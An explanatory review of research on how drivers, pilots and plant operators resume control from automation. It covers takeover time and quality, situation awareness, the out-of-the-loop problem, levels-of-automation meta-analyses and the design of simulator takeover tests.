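# Measuring how well people take back control from automation

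## What happens when automation hands control back

A takeover happens when a person resumes a task that an automated system had been performing. Drivers take over from cars that steer themselves, pilots from autopilots, and operators from the software that runs a power station. The person may have done nothing for minutes or hours, and tends to be called on just when the task has become too hard for the machine. Researchers try to measure how soon the person acts, how well they act, and whether they understand the situation. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving, where a takeover can be over within 15 seconds and a simulator can record steering, pedal use and the driver's eye movements.

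### A handback on the motorway

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The experimenters told the drivers that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it alerted them. They also gave them a visual task on a screen to keep their eyes off the road. After about fourteen minutes, the car approached a crash blocking its lane, which the vehicle in front had hidden. Half the drivers got 7 seconds' warning and half got 5.

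For an average driver with 7 seconds to take back control, the handback goes roughly like this. At zero seconds, the vehicle in front swerves into the middle lane, revealing crashed cars about 233 metres ahead. A tone sounds and an icon lights up behind the steering wheel. This signal is the *takeover request*. The 7 seconds are the *time budget*, which is the time from the request until the car would reach the system's limit or hit something.

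The driver sees the road at about 0.9 seconds and touches the wheel at about 1.8 seconds. Both averages come from a later paper by Gold and Bengler, as reported in *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015). The driver now has to choose between stopping in the lane and swerving around the wreck. The middle lane is free, but after looking at a screen for the last half-minute, the driver can't know that without checking the mirror and glancing over a shoulder.

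Drivers make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake 2.89 seconds after the takeover request, according to figures collected in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. This interval is called the *takeover time*. It is measured to the first deliberate action because a hand landing on a steering wheel usually nudges it. By the end of the takeover time, the car has covered about 96 metres, and about 4.1 seconds remain for the manoeuvre itself.

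How the driver uses those seconds determines the *takeover quality*, meaning how safe, correct and smooth their control is once they have acted. One driver might signal, check and move smoothly into the middle lane, while another brakes hard. After passing the wreck, either may wander in the lane or hold an odd speed for a while. The *stabilisation time* runs from the request until the driver's control is back to their normal manual standard. The International Organization for Standardization's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) treats this recovery as a separate phase after the driver's intervention.

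The steps overlap more than they appear to on a timeline. Zeeb and colleagues propose a model in which the driver starts making sense of the scene while still moving their hands to the wheel, so the slower of the two processes determines how long the takeover takes.

The same experiment shows why latency (how late the action comes) and accuracy (whether it is the right action) need separate measurements. Drivers with only 5 seconds of warning had a shorter takeover time, 2.10 seconds on average, than drivers with a longer warning, but they braked more and made fewer mirror and shoulder checks. Three of the fifteen whose data were included came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

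Gold and colleagues also ran a comparison group who were driving by hand when they came upon the same crash. The automated groups' strongest accelerations, in any direction, averaged 6.81 m/s² with 5 seconds' warning and 5.67 m/s² with 7. For the manual drivers, the corresponding averages were 2.89 and 1.78 m/s². The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence against the shorter warning comes from the braking, the swerves and the missed checks. The larger difference between automated and manual driving was significant, though it is based on only thirteen manual drivers.

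### Who has to watch the road

Those drivers were allowed to look away. Whether a real driver is allowed to depends on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE International defines on a scale from 0 to 5. Only two of these levels matter much here.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed. The person must supervise constantly and is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering, according to PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives and monitors the road itself. The person has no duty to monitor anything while the feature is on but must stay available to resume driving on request, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body for carmakers. BMW decided to follow Mercedes-Benz in dropping its Level 3 system, as electrive's *Following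 Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported. Volkswagen, however, has begun testing a Level 3 system in China and aims to deliver it in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets approval rules for cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision, requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car must also brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent. Drivers in Gold's simulator had none of these protections, which probably rushed them.

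### In, on and out of the loop

In a control loop, a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. A person driving by hand is part of such a loop. Writers have disagreed about when a driver leaves it. Some called drivers out of the loop as soon as they gave up the wheel and pedals, others only once they stopped paying attention to the road. An attentive Level 2 driver is out of the loop only by the first definition.

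Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, tried to settle the matter. They were a working group of specialists from universities, research institutes and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan, and they admit that at the outset they disagreed among themselves about what the loop was. Their solution uses two dimensions, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the driving situation:

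| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **In physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Not in physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A Level 2 driver who does what the carmaker requires is on the loop. Level 3 systems are designed to let the driver be out of the loop, for example while reading.

The top right-hand cell is odd because it means that someone can be steering and still be out of the loop. This is possible because Merat and colleagues count drivers as monitoring only if they both attend to the road and understand how the situation will develop. A daydreaming driver in an ordinary car does not meet that standard. The driver in the simulator also falls short, for a moment at least, because they have their hands on the wheel at 1.8 seconds but may have no idea what is in the next lane.

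Similarly, under the UN regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a takeover request switches the automation off only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because the driver is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. Drivers can separately override the system by steering or braking. The attentiveness check is a weaker standard than that of Merat and colleagues, because a camera can show where someone is looking but little about what they have understood.

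Merat and colleagues also stress that the three states are regions of a continuum. Physical control comes in degrees. A system may steer but still pass continuous forces through the wheel to the driver's hands, which keeps the driver partly in the steering loop. The effort of paying attention varies too. An experienced driver can monitor a familiar road almost automatically and still be in the loop, while an unfamiliar junction takes conscious concentration. If people come back into the loop by degrees, there is no single moment of return to measure, and every takeover time depends on which visible event someone chose to count.

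The understanding that monitoring requires has a name of its own, *situation awareness*. Merat and colleagues take the definition from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems. It has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the things that matter. The driver sees stationary cars ahead and a van in the left-hand mirror.
2. Comprehension: working out what they mean. The lane is blocked, and the van is in the lane the driver wants.
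3. Projection: anticipating what comes next. The van is gaining and will be alongside before the lane change is complete.

Each level depends on the one before it, so a driver who never looks in the mirror cannot project what the van will do. In both of Gold's automated groups, only a minority of drivers checked over their shoulder. The middle lane was empty by design, but Gold and colleagues point out that some of these apparently successful lane changes could have ended in a collision if it had been occupied.

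### Requested, forced and chosen takeovers

So far the car has asked for help. It does not always do so, and ISO separates takeovers according to what sets them off.

In a requested handback, the system detects its own limit and signals to the driver. ISO's example is a motorway system that detects an internal error and calls for the driver. How much warning the system can give depends on the limit. It can give warning of a motorway exit long in advance, but may have only moderate notice of roadworks and almost none of a problem at the edge of its sensors' range.

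In a *silent failure*, the automation stops working correctly without alerting the person. In an example from ISO, a Level 2 car in a construction zone follows lane markings that no longer apply, and the driver notices and overrides the steering. Because there is no takeover request, takeover time and time budget both have to be measured from the critical event, and takeover time includes however long the driver took to notice the problem. Drivers who never notice have no takeover time, so an average over those who responded leaves out the worst cases.

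Silent failures should in principle be a Level 2 problem, because a Level 3 system by definition recognises all of its own limits. Experiments often build in that assumption. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath used a simulated car that never missed a limit or gave a false alarm, and they told the drivers so. Results from such a car apply to requested handbacks but are poor evidence about what people do when no request comes.

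In the third kind of takeover, the person chooses to take control. In ISO's example, a driver in a traffic jam switches the system off to leave the motorway and find a faster route. The driver can look around first and pick the moment. Researchers can't measure takeover time because there is no request or critical event to start timing from, but they can still judge how well the person drives afterwards. Records from real roads that mix chosen takeovers with forced ones are likely to overstate how well drivers take over in an emergency.

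### Why takeover time is not enough

A short takeover time does not rule out two problems. The response may be fast but wrong, as it was for the drivers who swerved onto the hard shoulder. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) restate the finding from intervening research that quick responses can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking and large sideways movements. The other problem is that the person may take the controls without having understood the situation.

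Zeeb and colleagues sorted 89 drivers into high-, medium- and low-risk groups by how they divided their gaze between the road and another task while the car drove itself. Then a broken-down vehicle appeared ahead, with a convoy blocking the next lane, and the drivers had between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds to avoid a collision. All three groups got their hands and feet into position equally quickly, but the high-risk drivers reacted later and more often did the wrong thing. They concluded that takeover time depends mostly on thinking rather than movement. Because the drivers chose how much to look at the road, those who looked away most may also be worse in emergencies for other reasons. Still, the study shows that having hands on the wheel is a poor sign that a driver is ready to take over.

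The speed and quality of a takeover may also depend on partly different things in the driver. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and Anvari, 2025) used simulator data to predict several measures of a takeover. Better situation awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. Spare capacity, roughly the mental resources a driver has left over, had more influence on quality. If that holds up, speed alone is not enough to measure quality, because a change that improves one may not affect the other.

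Kuehn and colleagues tested 60 drivers and measured how long they took to understand the traffic as well as to act, using first glances at the mirror and speedometer as rough signs of understanding. Among drivers distracted by a game of Tetris, 90 per cent had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds of the request to take over, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for the same share to have made those glances. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres in a five-second gap. Yet when a hazard immediately followed the request, the drivers coming out of automation braked no later than the manual drivers and kept no less distance from the vehicle in front, and the heavily distracted ones drove somewhat more slowly afterwards. A test that measured only braking would therefore have passed these drivers as fit to take over, including many who would have failed a test based on glances.

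## The out-of-the-loop problem and the evidence for it

The drivers who braked on time but checked their mirrors late are a modern example of the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which people who have stopped doing a task themselves tend to resume it slowly or badly. Researchers were studying the problem decades before cars could steer themselves, mostly with simulated aircraft and industrial plants. They have good evidence that people can be slower to notice a fault when they are only watching. They are less certain whether more automation generally makes the takeover worse, and still argue about it.

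### Controlling and watching

In the 1970s it was unclear whether people detect faults better when they control a system or when they watch automation control it. A pilot who leaves the flying to an autopilot has more attention to spare for the instruments. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. In Young's, people watching a display took two to five times as long to detect a change in the system as people controlling it. In Ephrath's, which used a simulated landing, the watchers missed fewer faults and detected them sooner. Ephrath attributed the difference to the workload of flying.

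Wickens and Kessel thought that controllers should have two advantages in detecting faults. They know what they have just told the system to do, so they can compare its response with the one they expected. They can also feel their hand working differently as they adjust to a fault. But the better they adjust, the less the fault shows on the screen.

Wickens and Kessel had five people either use a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watch an autopilot do it. From time to time, the computer changed how the cursor responded, which made it harder to hold steady. People detected these changes faster when they were in control, though slightly less accurately. Wickens and Kessel attributed the faster detection to the extra information people got through the hand on the stick.

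All five participants in the earlier study had practised both roles, which may have blurred the difference between the roles. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore put 18 students into separate groups that spent three days either controlling or watching. This time the controllers were faster and more accurate. The gap on a combined score for speed and accuracy was about five times as wide as in the earlier study. Adding a second task hurt the controllers more than the watchers, much as Ephrath's explanation would suggest, but the controllers still performed better.

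Some of the students then swapped roles. Those who had controlled first became better at watching than people new to the task. A comparison group who kept watching for another three days did not improve in the same way, so the benefit probably came from the manual practice. Watching first gave later controllers only a small advantage, which disappeared by the second day of testing. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported the same asymmetry. If it holds outside the laboratory, automation that deprives people of manual practice will eventually make them worse at supervising it as well as at taking over from it.

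The students in these experiments reported a fault by pulling a trigger, and the computer then fixed the system. The results therefore don't show how well people recover from a failure once they have noticed it, which matters for takeovers.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed recovery in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which reports no experiment. The paper argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the situations nobody foresaw, which are often the hardest. The operator therefore needs more skill than before, but gets less practice because the machine does the routine work.

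Bainbridge saw a similar difficulty in monitoring. People can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. They also can't easily check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster and weighs more information than they do. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

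She also distinguished between long-term skill and a feel for what the process is doing at the moment. She noted that operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. A driver with 7 seconds' warning can't do that. This matters for testing because someone could have kept all their skill and still lack a feel for the current situation, or the reverse, and a single takeover time can't show which is missing.

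### The 1995 experiment

Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness appears in the previous section, and E. O. Kiris published an experiment in 1995 that measured both awareness and performance after a failure. The participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends a choice by applying rules based on specialists' knowledge. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

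1. The person decided without help.
2. The system made recommendations and the person chose.
3. The system chose, but needed the person's consent to act.
4. The system acted unless the person vetoed the decision.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding by hand. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, and keeping some control over the decision reduced the loss of awareness. The loss was in comprehension, since people under full automation perceived the basic information about as well as the others but were worse at saying what it meant.

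That pattern helps to choose between the explanations that Endsley and Kiris considered. Two were a lapse of vigilance, in which the person stops looking because nothing happens, and overtrust, often called complacency, in which the person sees no need to check. In either case, we would expect people to have missed the information. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a computer make a choice can take in the facts without working out how they fit together, which they would have to do to make the choice themselves.

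Their other candidates were changed feedback and lost skill, and a short experiment on a screen is poorly suited to detecting either. Feedback changes when automation removes or masks the signs that a person used to rely on. In *The Internal Model*, the watchers lost the feel of the stick. Kaber and Endsley describe a more serious case in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, so the crew did not realise how much trouble they were in until the aircraft fell thousands of feet.

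The 1995 result also does not rule out overtrust elsewhere. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two experiments in which an automated aid gave a wrong diagnosis of a fault. In one, 21 per cent of participants acted on the diagnosis, and in the other, 75 per cent did. Most of those who acted on it had not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues also identified a subtler form, in which people look at the contradictory reading but fail to take it in, so eye-tracking alone would count them as attentive.

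### Is a middle level of automation best?

If passive processing is the problem, one remedy is to automate only part of the task and leave the person enough to do. Kaber and Endsley tested this idea with ten levels of automation. In each level, they assigned monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached its centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

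In some trials, the automation failed three times at random, and each time the student had to work by hand for one minute. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked questions about what was happening. While everything worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out their decisions. After a failure, students who had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process took longer to regain control and then got less done than those who had been handling boxes one at a time. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students who lined up boxes had been thinking about future tasks and paying too little attention to the present one.

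Contrary to the usual account, students understood the state of the task better when the computer helped to select the strategy or selected it alone, including under full automation. The level that Kaber and Endsley call automated decision making was among the best for comprehension but among the worst for recovery. People can therefore score well on an awareness test and still take over badly, at least if the questions don't cover what they need to know when the automation stops.

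In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that automating the implementation of decisions helped people most in normal operation, but that they recovered worse from failures when that work was automated. "Keep the person in the loop" is therefore too vague a rule for deciding what to automate.

### Eighteen experiments combined

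Experiments had produced conflicting results, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They predicted that more automation would improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. This prediction has become known as the lumberjack effect, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues sum up in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

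The *degree of automation* (DOA) rises when a system does more of the work at one stage or takes on later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses it. This definition ranks systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are, so it can't show that one is twice as automated as another.

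For that reason, Onnasch and colleagues used Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions in an experiment. A pair is concordant if the more automated condition also had the higher score, and discordant if it had the lower one. With no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

A value of +1 means that the score rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step. If some conditions tie on the score, the usual correction replaces the denominator with √(all pairs × untied pairs). For example, five levels of automation make ten pairs. If seven are discordant and three are ties, τ = −7/√(10 × 7), or about −.84. The meta-analysis reports this value for the 1995 navigation experiment, both for situation awareness and for *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well people do a task by hand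 after a period of automation.

The researchers calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the results:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | <.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The benefit in routine operation is well supported, but the costs to return-to-manual performance and awareness are less so. Of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance, five had negative values, three were at or near zero and one was positive. For awareness, five were negative, four were zero and two were positive. The significance tests were one-tailed, so they tested for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have doubled the p-values, and neither cost would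 have been significant at the usual .05 threshold.

Onnasch and colleagues put more weight on the boundary between automating analysis and automating the choice of action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ for return-to-manual performance was −.90, far stronger than in the full set. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the action keep up the understanding they will need after a breakdown. They advise leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work would be a serious concern.

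However, the −.90 comes from only two experiments, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. In the 2012 experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, either without help or with one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student agreed. Difficulty in returning to manual control emerged with the third aid. This suggests that return-to-manual performance suffers when automation carries out actions as well as choosing them, which is one stage later than the proposed boundary and closer to what Endsley and Kaber found in 1999. The evidence for a boundary is interesting, but there is too little of it to determine where the boundary is.

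Some experiments contradict the general pattern. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Lorenz and others, in which an aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. People who had used this aid did better after it failed completely than people whose aid only made recommendations. The first group had apparently spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. The two groups worked under different time pressure, so the type of aid may not fully explain the difference, but the result suggests that what people do while the automation is running matters as much as how much of the task it has taken over.

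### Professionals in realistic work

Almost all of this evidence comes from students who learned an artificial task shortly before the test. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that it can't support advice about power stations or cockpits. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and the military personnel in one of those were working outside their expertise. These four showed hardly any sign of the predicted drawbacks. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and its τ was zero.

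Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation. One weakness is that the method scores every non-significant difference as zero, a tie, whatever its size. The air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable (p = .14), but this difference is scored as zero. Small experiments will often produce such zeros. This is also a problem for the critics' argument, because zeros from a few small studies of professionals are weak evidence that the effect is absent.

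Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to ranking the systems themselves is harder to answer. They cite a working group on flight-deck automation, which found that several airlines had tried to define levels of automation for their pilots and then given up. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning report that David Kaber agrees the results are inconsistent but wants more finely grained models, and would keep the existing ones until something better is available. They reply that 65 years is long enough to wait for useful predictions.

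Jamieson and Skraaning had also run their own test, which they later published in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked through procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, by hand and with three degrees of computer support. During a test of the pressure relief system, a valve failed to close, and the crews had to deal with the consequences. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling the failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness increased, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

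Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve belonged to the plant. The computer that guided the procedures never failed, so it may simply have gone on helping.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
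- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between normal running and failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. The differences in response time (p = .78) and task performance (p = .70) were still far from significant. They also point out that crews might dislike an unfamiliar system for reasons unrelated to how well they perform with it. They defend the questionnaire on the grounds that the standard alternative interrupts a realistic exercise to ask questions, which can disturb the work the experiment is meant to observe.

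The disagreement over the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to examine what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers often define it too narrowly or too broadly, and they use aviation accidents to show the difficulty. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a faulty altimeter reading led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power during the approach. The throttle responded to the reading as designed, but for the pilots it was still a silent failure. A test that only switches the automation off would not have prepared anyone for it.

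The nuclear experiment is good evidence about whether crews using automated procedures can still cope when the plant breaks. It is much weaker evidence about takeovers, because the automation remained available throughout. Nobody has yet settled how far the laboratory results apply to professionals who lose the automation. Designers still use the levels-of-automation framework, and *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of a shared language for design. That may be a reasonable use, but a safety case has to predict how people will perform, which a shared vocabulary doesn't need to do.

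### What a takeover measurement has to include

Because the degree of automation predicts so little by itself, each system needs its own test. The disputes above show why that test needs a manual baseline, meaning people who face the same event without having used the automation. If a driver takes 3 seconds to respond to a crash ahead, only this comparison can show how much of the delay came from automation and how much from the crash being hard to see. The choice of baseline also matters, because in the tracking experiments the difference between controlling and watching was far smaller when the same people did both than when separate groups did. Using the same people reduces the effect of individual differences, but practice in one role may change how they perform in the other.

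Noticing a failure and recovering from it need separate scores. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, similarly divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. The tracking experiments measured only detection. Kaber and Endsley handed control to the students at each failure, so they measured mainly recovery. In a silent failure, a person has to do both, and the time from the failure to the first action can't distinguish someone who noticed late from someone who noticed at once but didn't know what to do. A better alarm might help the first person but would do little for the second.

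Awareness needs a direct test, because neither response speed nor the degree of automation is a reliable substitute. The questions should be about the current situation, such as whether the valve is open or whether there is a van in the next lane. People can answer general questions about what matters by drawing on training and experience from before the session. Even a good awareness score needs to be considered alongside the recovery score, since the students who best understood the boxes on the screen were sometimes among the slowest to regain control.

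All of these experiments were too short to measure the loss of skill. Participants had usually learned the task only hours or days earlier, so poor performance after the automation failed could reflect poor awareness of the situation, but hardly years of disuse. A pilot who takes over well after two hours on autopilot may still be losing the ability to fly by hand over two years. Detecting that loss requires testing the same people repeatedly without automation, starting before they come to depend on it.

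## Designing a takeover test

Published average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that range comes from how researchers set up their tests. In one experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest experiment, the request started a 60-second countdown, so participants did not need to hurry. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. It is the best single guide to how each design choice affects takeover time, though it does not cover takeover quality.

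### Three ways of comparing studies

Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within single studies. If an experiment tested people with and without a phone in their hand, for example, the researchers subtracted one average takeover time from the other. Because the rest of the test stayed the same, the difference is reasonable evidence of the phone's effect. They then averaged such differences across experiments, giving each experiment the same weight regardless of its size.

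Some of these averages come from very few experiments. The significance test used can't give a p-value below .05 with fewer than six experiments. Even if five experiments all find an effect in the same direction, p = 2 × 0.5⁵, or .0625.

They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages. This uses much more data, but it mixes up the effects of features that tend to occur together. For example, takeovers that called for a complex decision averaged 2.66 seconds, while those that only required the driver to steady the car on a straight road averaged 3.43 seconds. The complex takeovers were probably faster because researchers had tended to put them in urgent situations.

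The third method, a mixed model, fits all the averages at once but gives each study its own starting level, so that a laboratory with generally slow results doesn't distort the comparison. Leaving out the terms for missing data and random variation, the model is:

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (sound in the request) − 0.180 (vibration in the request) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) + 0.182 (other road users to consider) − 0.219 (medium urgency) − 0.466 (high urgency)

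Each bracket equals 1 if the condition applies and 0 otherwise. High urgency means a collision within about 8 seconds, or an instruction to react as fast as possible. For a Level 3 car with an audible request, a visual task on a fixed screen, high urgency and no traffic, the sum is 0.766, and e^0.766 gives 2.15 seconds.

Because the model uses logarithms, its effects multiply. A handheld device makes any takeover time 1.26 times as long, which adds 0.56 seconds to the 2.15 seconds above and 0.89 seconds to the 3.43 seconds the model gives for a similar takeover with low urgency.

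| Change to the test | Average change within studies (seconds) | Number of studies | Change in the mixed model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 | Six or more | +1.28 (low instead of high urgency) |
| Handheld device | +1.33 | Six or more | +0.56 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | Six or more | Not included |
| Request instead of none | −0.58 | Six or more | Not included |
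| Visual hands-free task instead of no task | +0.29 | Six or more | +0.20 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 | **Five or fewer** | −0.51 (adding sound) |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 | **Five or fewer** | Not included |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 | **Five or fewer** | Not included |
| Surrounding traffic | +0.49 | **Five or fewer** | +0.43 |

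These are averages over whatever contrasts the studies used, so the +1.35 for a longer time budget is not an effect per extra second.

### Participants and instructions

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and noted that many researchers recruit whoever is easiest to find. Age may affect takeover time less than expected. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect within studies, even though some compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

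Students alone are not an adequate sample. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-driving tasks worsened takeovers for older drivers but not for younger ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend also testing people over 80.

Participants' beliefs about the system are harder to control. The second part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), which gives guidance on designing takeover experiments, suggests screening people with a questionnaire about what they already know. The experimenter can then give everyone the same account of what the system does, its limits and what the driver has to do. Even so, people pick up ideas about automation, some of them wrong, from advertisements, news reports and other cars.

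The instructions can change what the test measures. If the experimenter asks people to take over as quickly as possible, the test measures how fast they can do so; otherwise, it measures when they choose to. Some experimenters explain in detail how the automation can fail, which suits a test of drivers who have read the manual. Others don't mention that it will fail, which suits a test of drivers who haven't.

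A common fault in takeover tests is that participants expect the request. In Zhang's within-study comparisons, people took over about half a second sooner when they could anticipate it, for example because requests came at regular intervals or the weather was getting worse. Laboratory participants are never wholly unsuspecting, because they know they are in an experiment. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) lists this knowledge among the limits of the evidence. Experimenters can reduce the problem by varying when the request comes and by including roadworks or slow traffic that the car passes without help. It also helps to ask participants afterwards whether they expected the request.

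### How long the automation runs

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, the takeover request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Such short periods allow many takeovers in a session, which helps when comparing tasks or traffic levels, but they can't show how someone responds after doing nothing for an hour.

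The effect of a longer period of automation probably depends on how people spend it. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes two experiments in which drivers did either an engaging quiz or a monotonous monitoring task. In one experiment, the two groups took over equally quickly after 25 minutes of automation. In the other, after 50 minutes, the monitoring group took 2.33 seconds to brake and the quiz group took 1.71. Four drivers in the monitoring group hit the obstacle, compared with two in the quiz group.

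The two durations come from separate experiments, so something else may have caused the change. But Soares and colleagues also describe a study in which longer automated periods led to slower reactions and sharper avoidance manoeuvres. Zhang and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect because so many papers omitted the duration, which is a good reason for every test report to state it. According to ISO, people become drowsy faster in simulators than on real roads, so a long laboratory drive may exaggerate the effect.

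Some experimenters let people fall asleep. Level 3 drivers are not supposed to sleep, because they must stay available to take over, but they may do it anyway, and more highly automated cars might allow it. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), 24 people tried to sleep in a simulator for 20, 40 and 60 minutes in separate evening sessions, after sleeping only about four hours the night before. When the automation started, the seat reclined to 45 degrees. At the end of the nap, the car raised the seat, sounded a warning and told them by voice that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. For comparison, they also took over after listening to a podcast for five minutes.

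The length of the nap made little difference to how people took over or drove afterwards, but the last stage of sleep before the takeover request mattered more. Takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage, N1. After the deeper stages, N2 and N3, people made more driving errors but their takeover times showed only a non-significant increase, so a test that measured only takeover time could have missed the main problem with waking from deeper sleep. Heart rate also rose after the deeper stages, even though brain activity still showed signs of sleep, so a fast pulse is poor evidence that a driver is properly awake.

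Tomzig and colleagues could control how long people napped but not which stage of sleep they woke from, so people who woke from deeper stages may have differed in other ways. The podcast drive was also much shorter than the naps and always came before the sleep drive in its session. People took over on a straight, empty road with no obstacle and 30 seconds' notice, so the experiment tested what is probably the best case for someone who has just woken up.

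### What the person does meanwhile

A test in which people only watch the road will make takeovers look quicker than they are likely to be in real use. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, combined Level 3 experiments and measured differences in takeover time with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Doing something active instead of monitoring lengthened takeover time by d = 0.66 (12 studies). Having to put something away first lengthened it by 0.63 (11 studies), and doing a visual task instead of a non-visual one lengthened it by 0.33 (nine studies).

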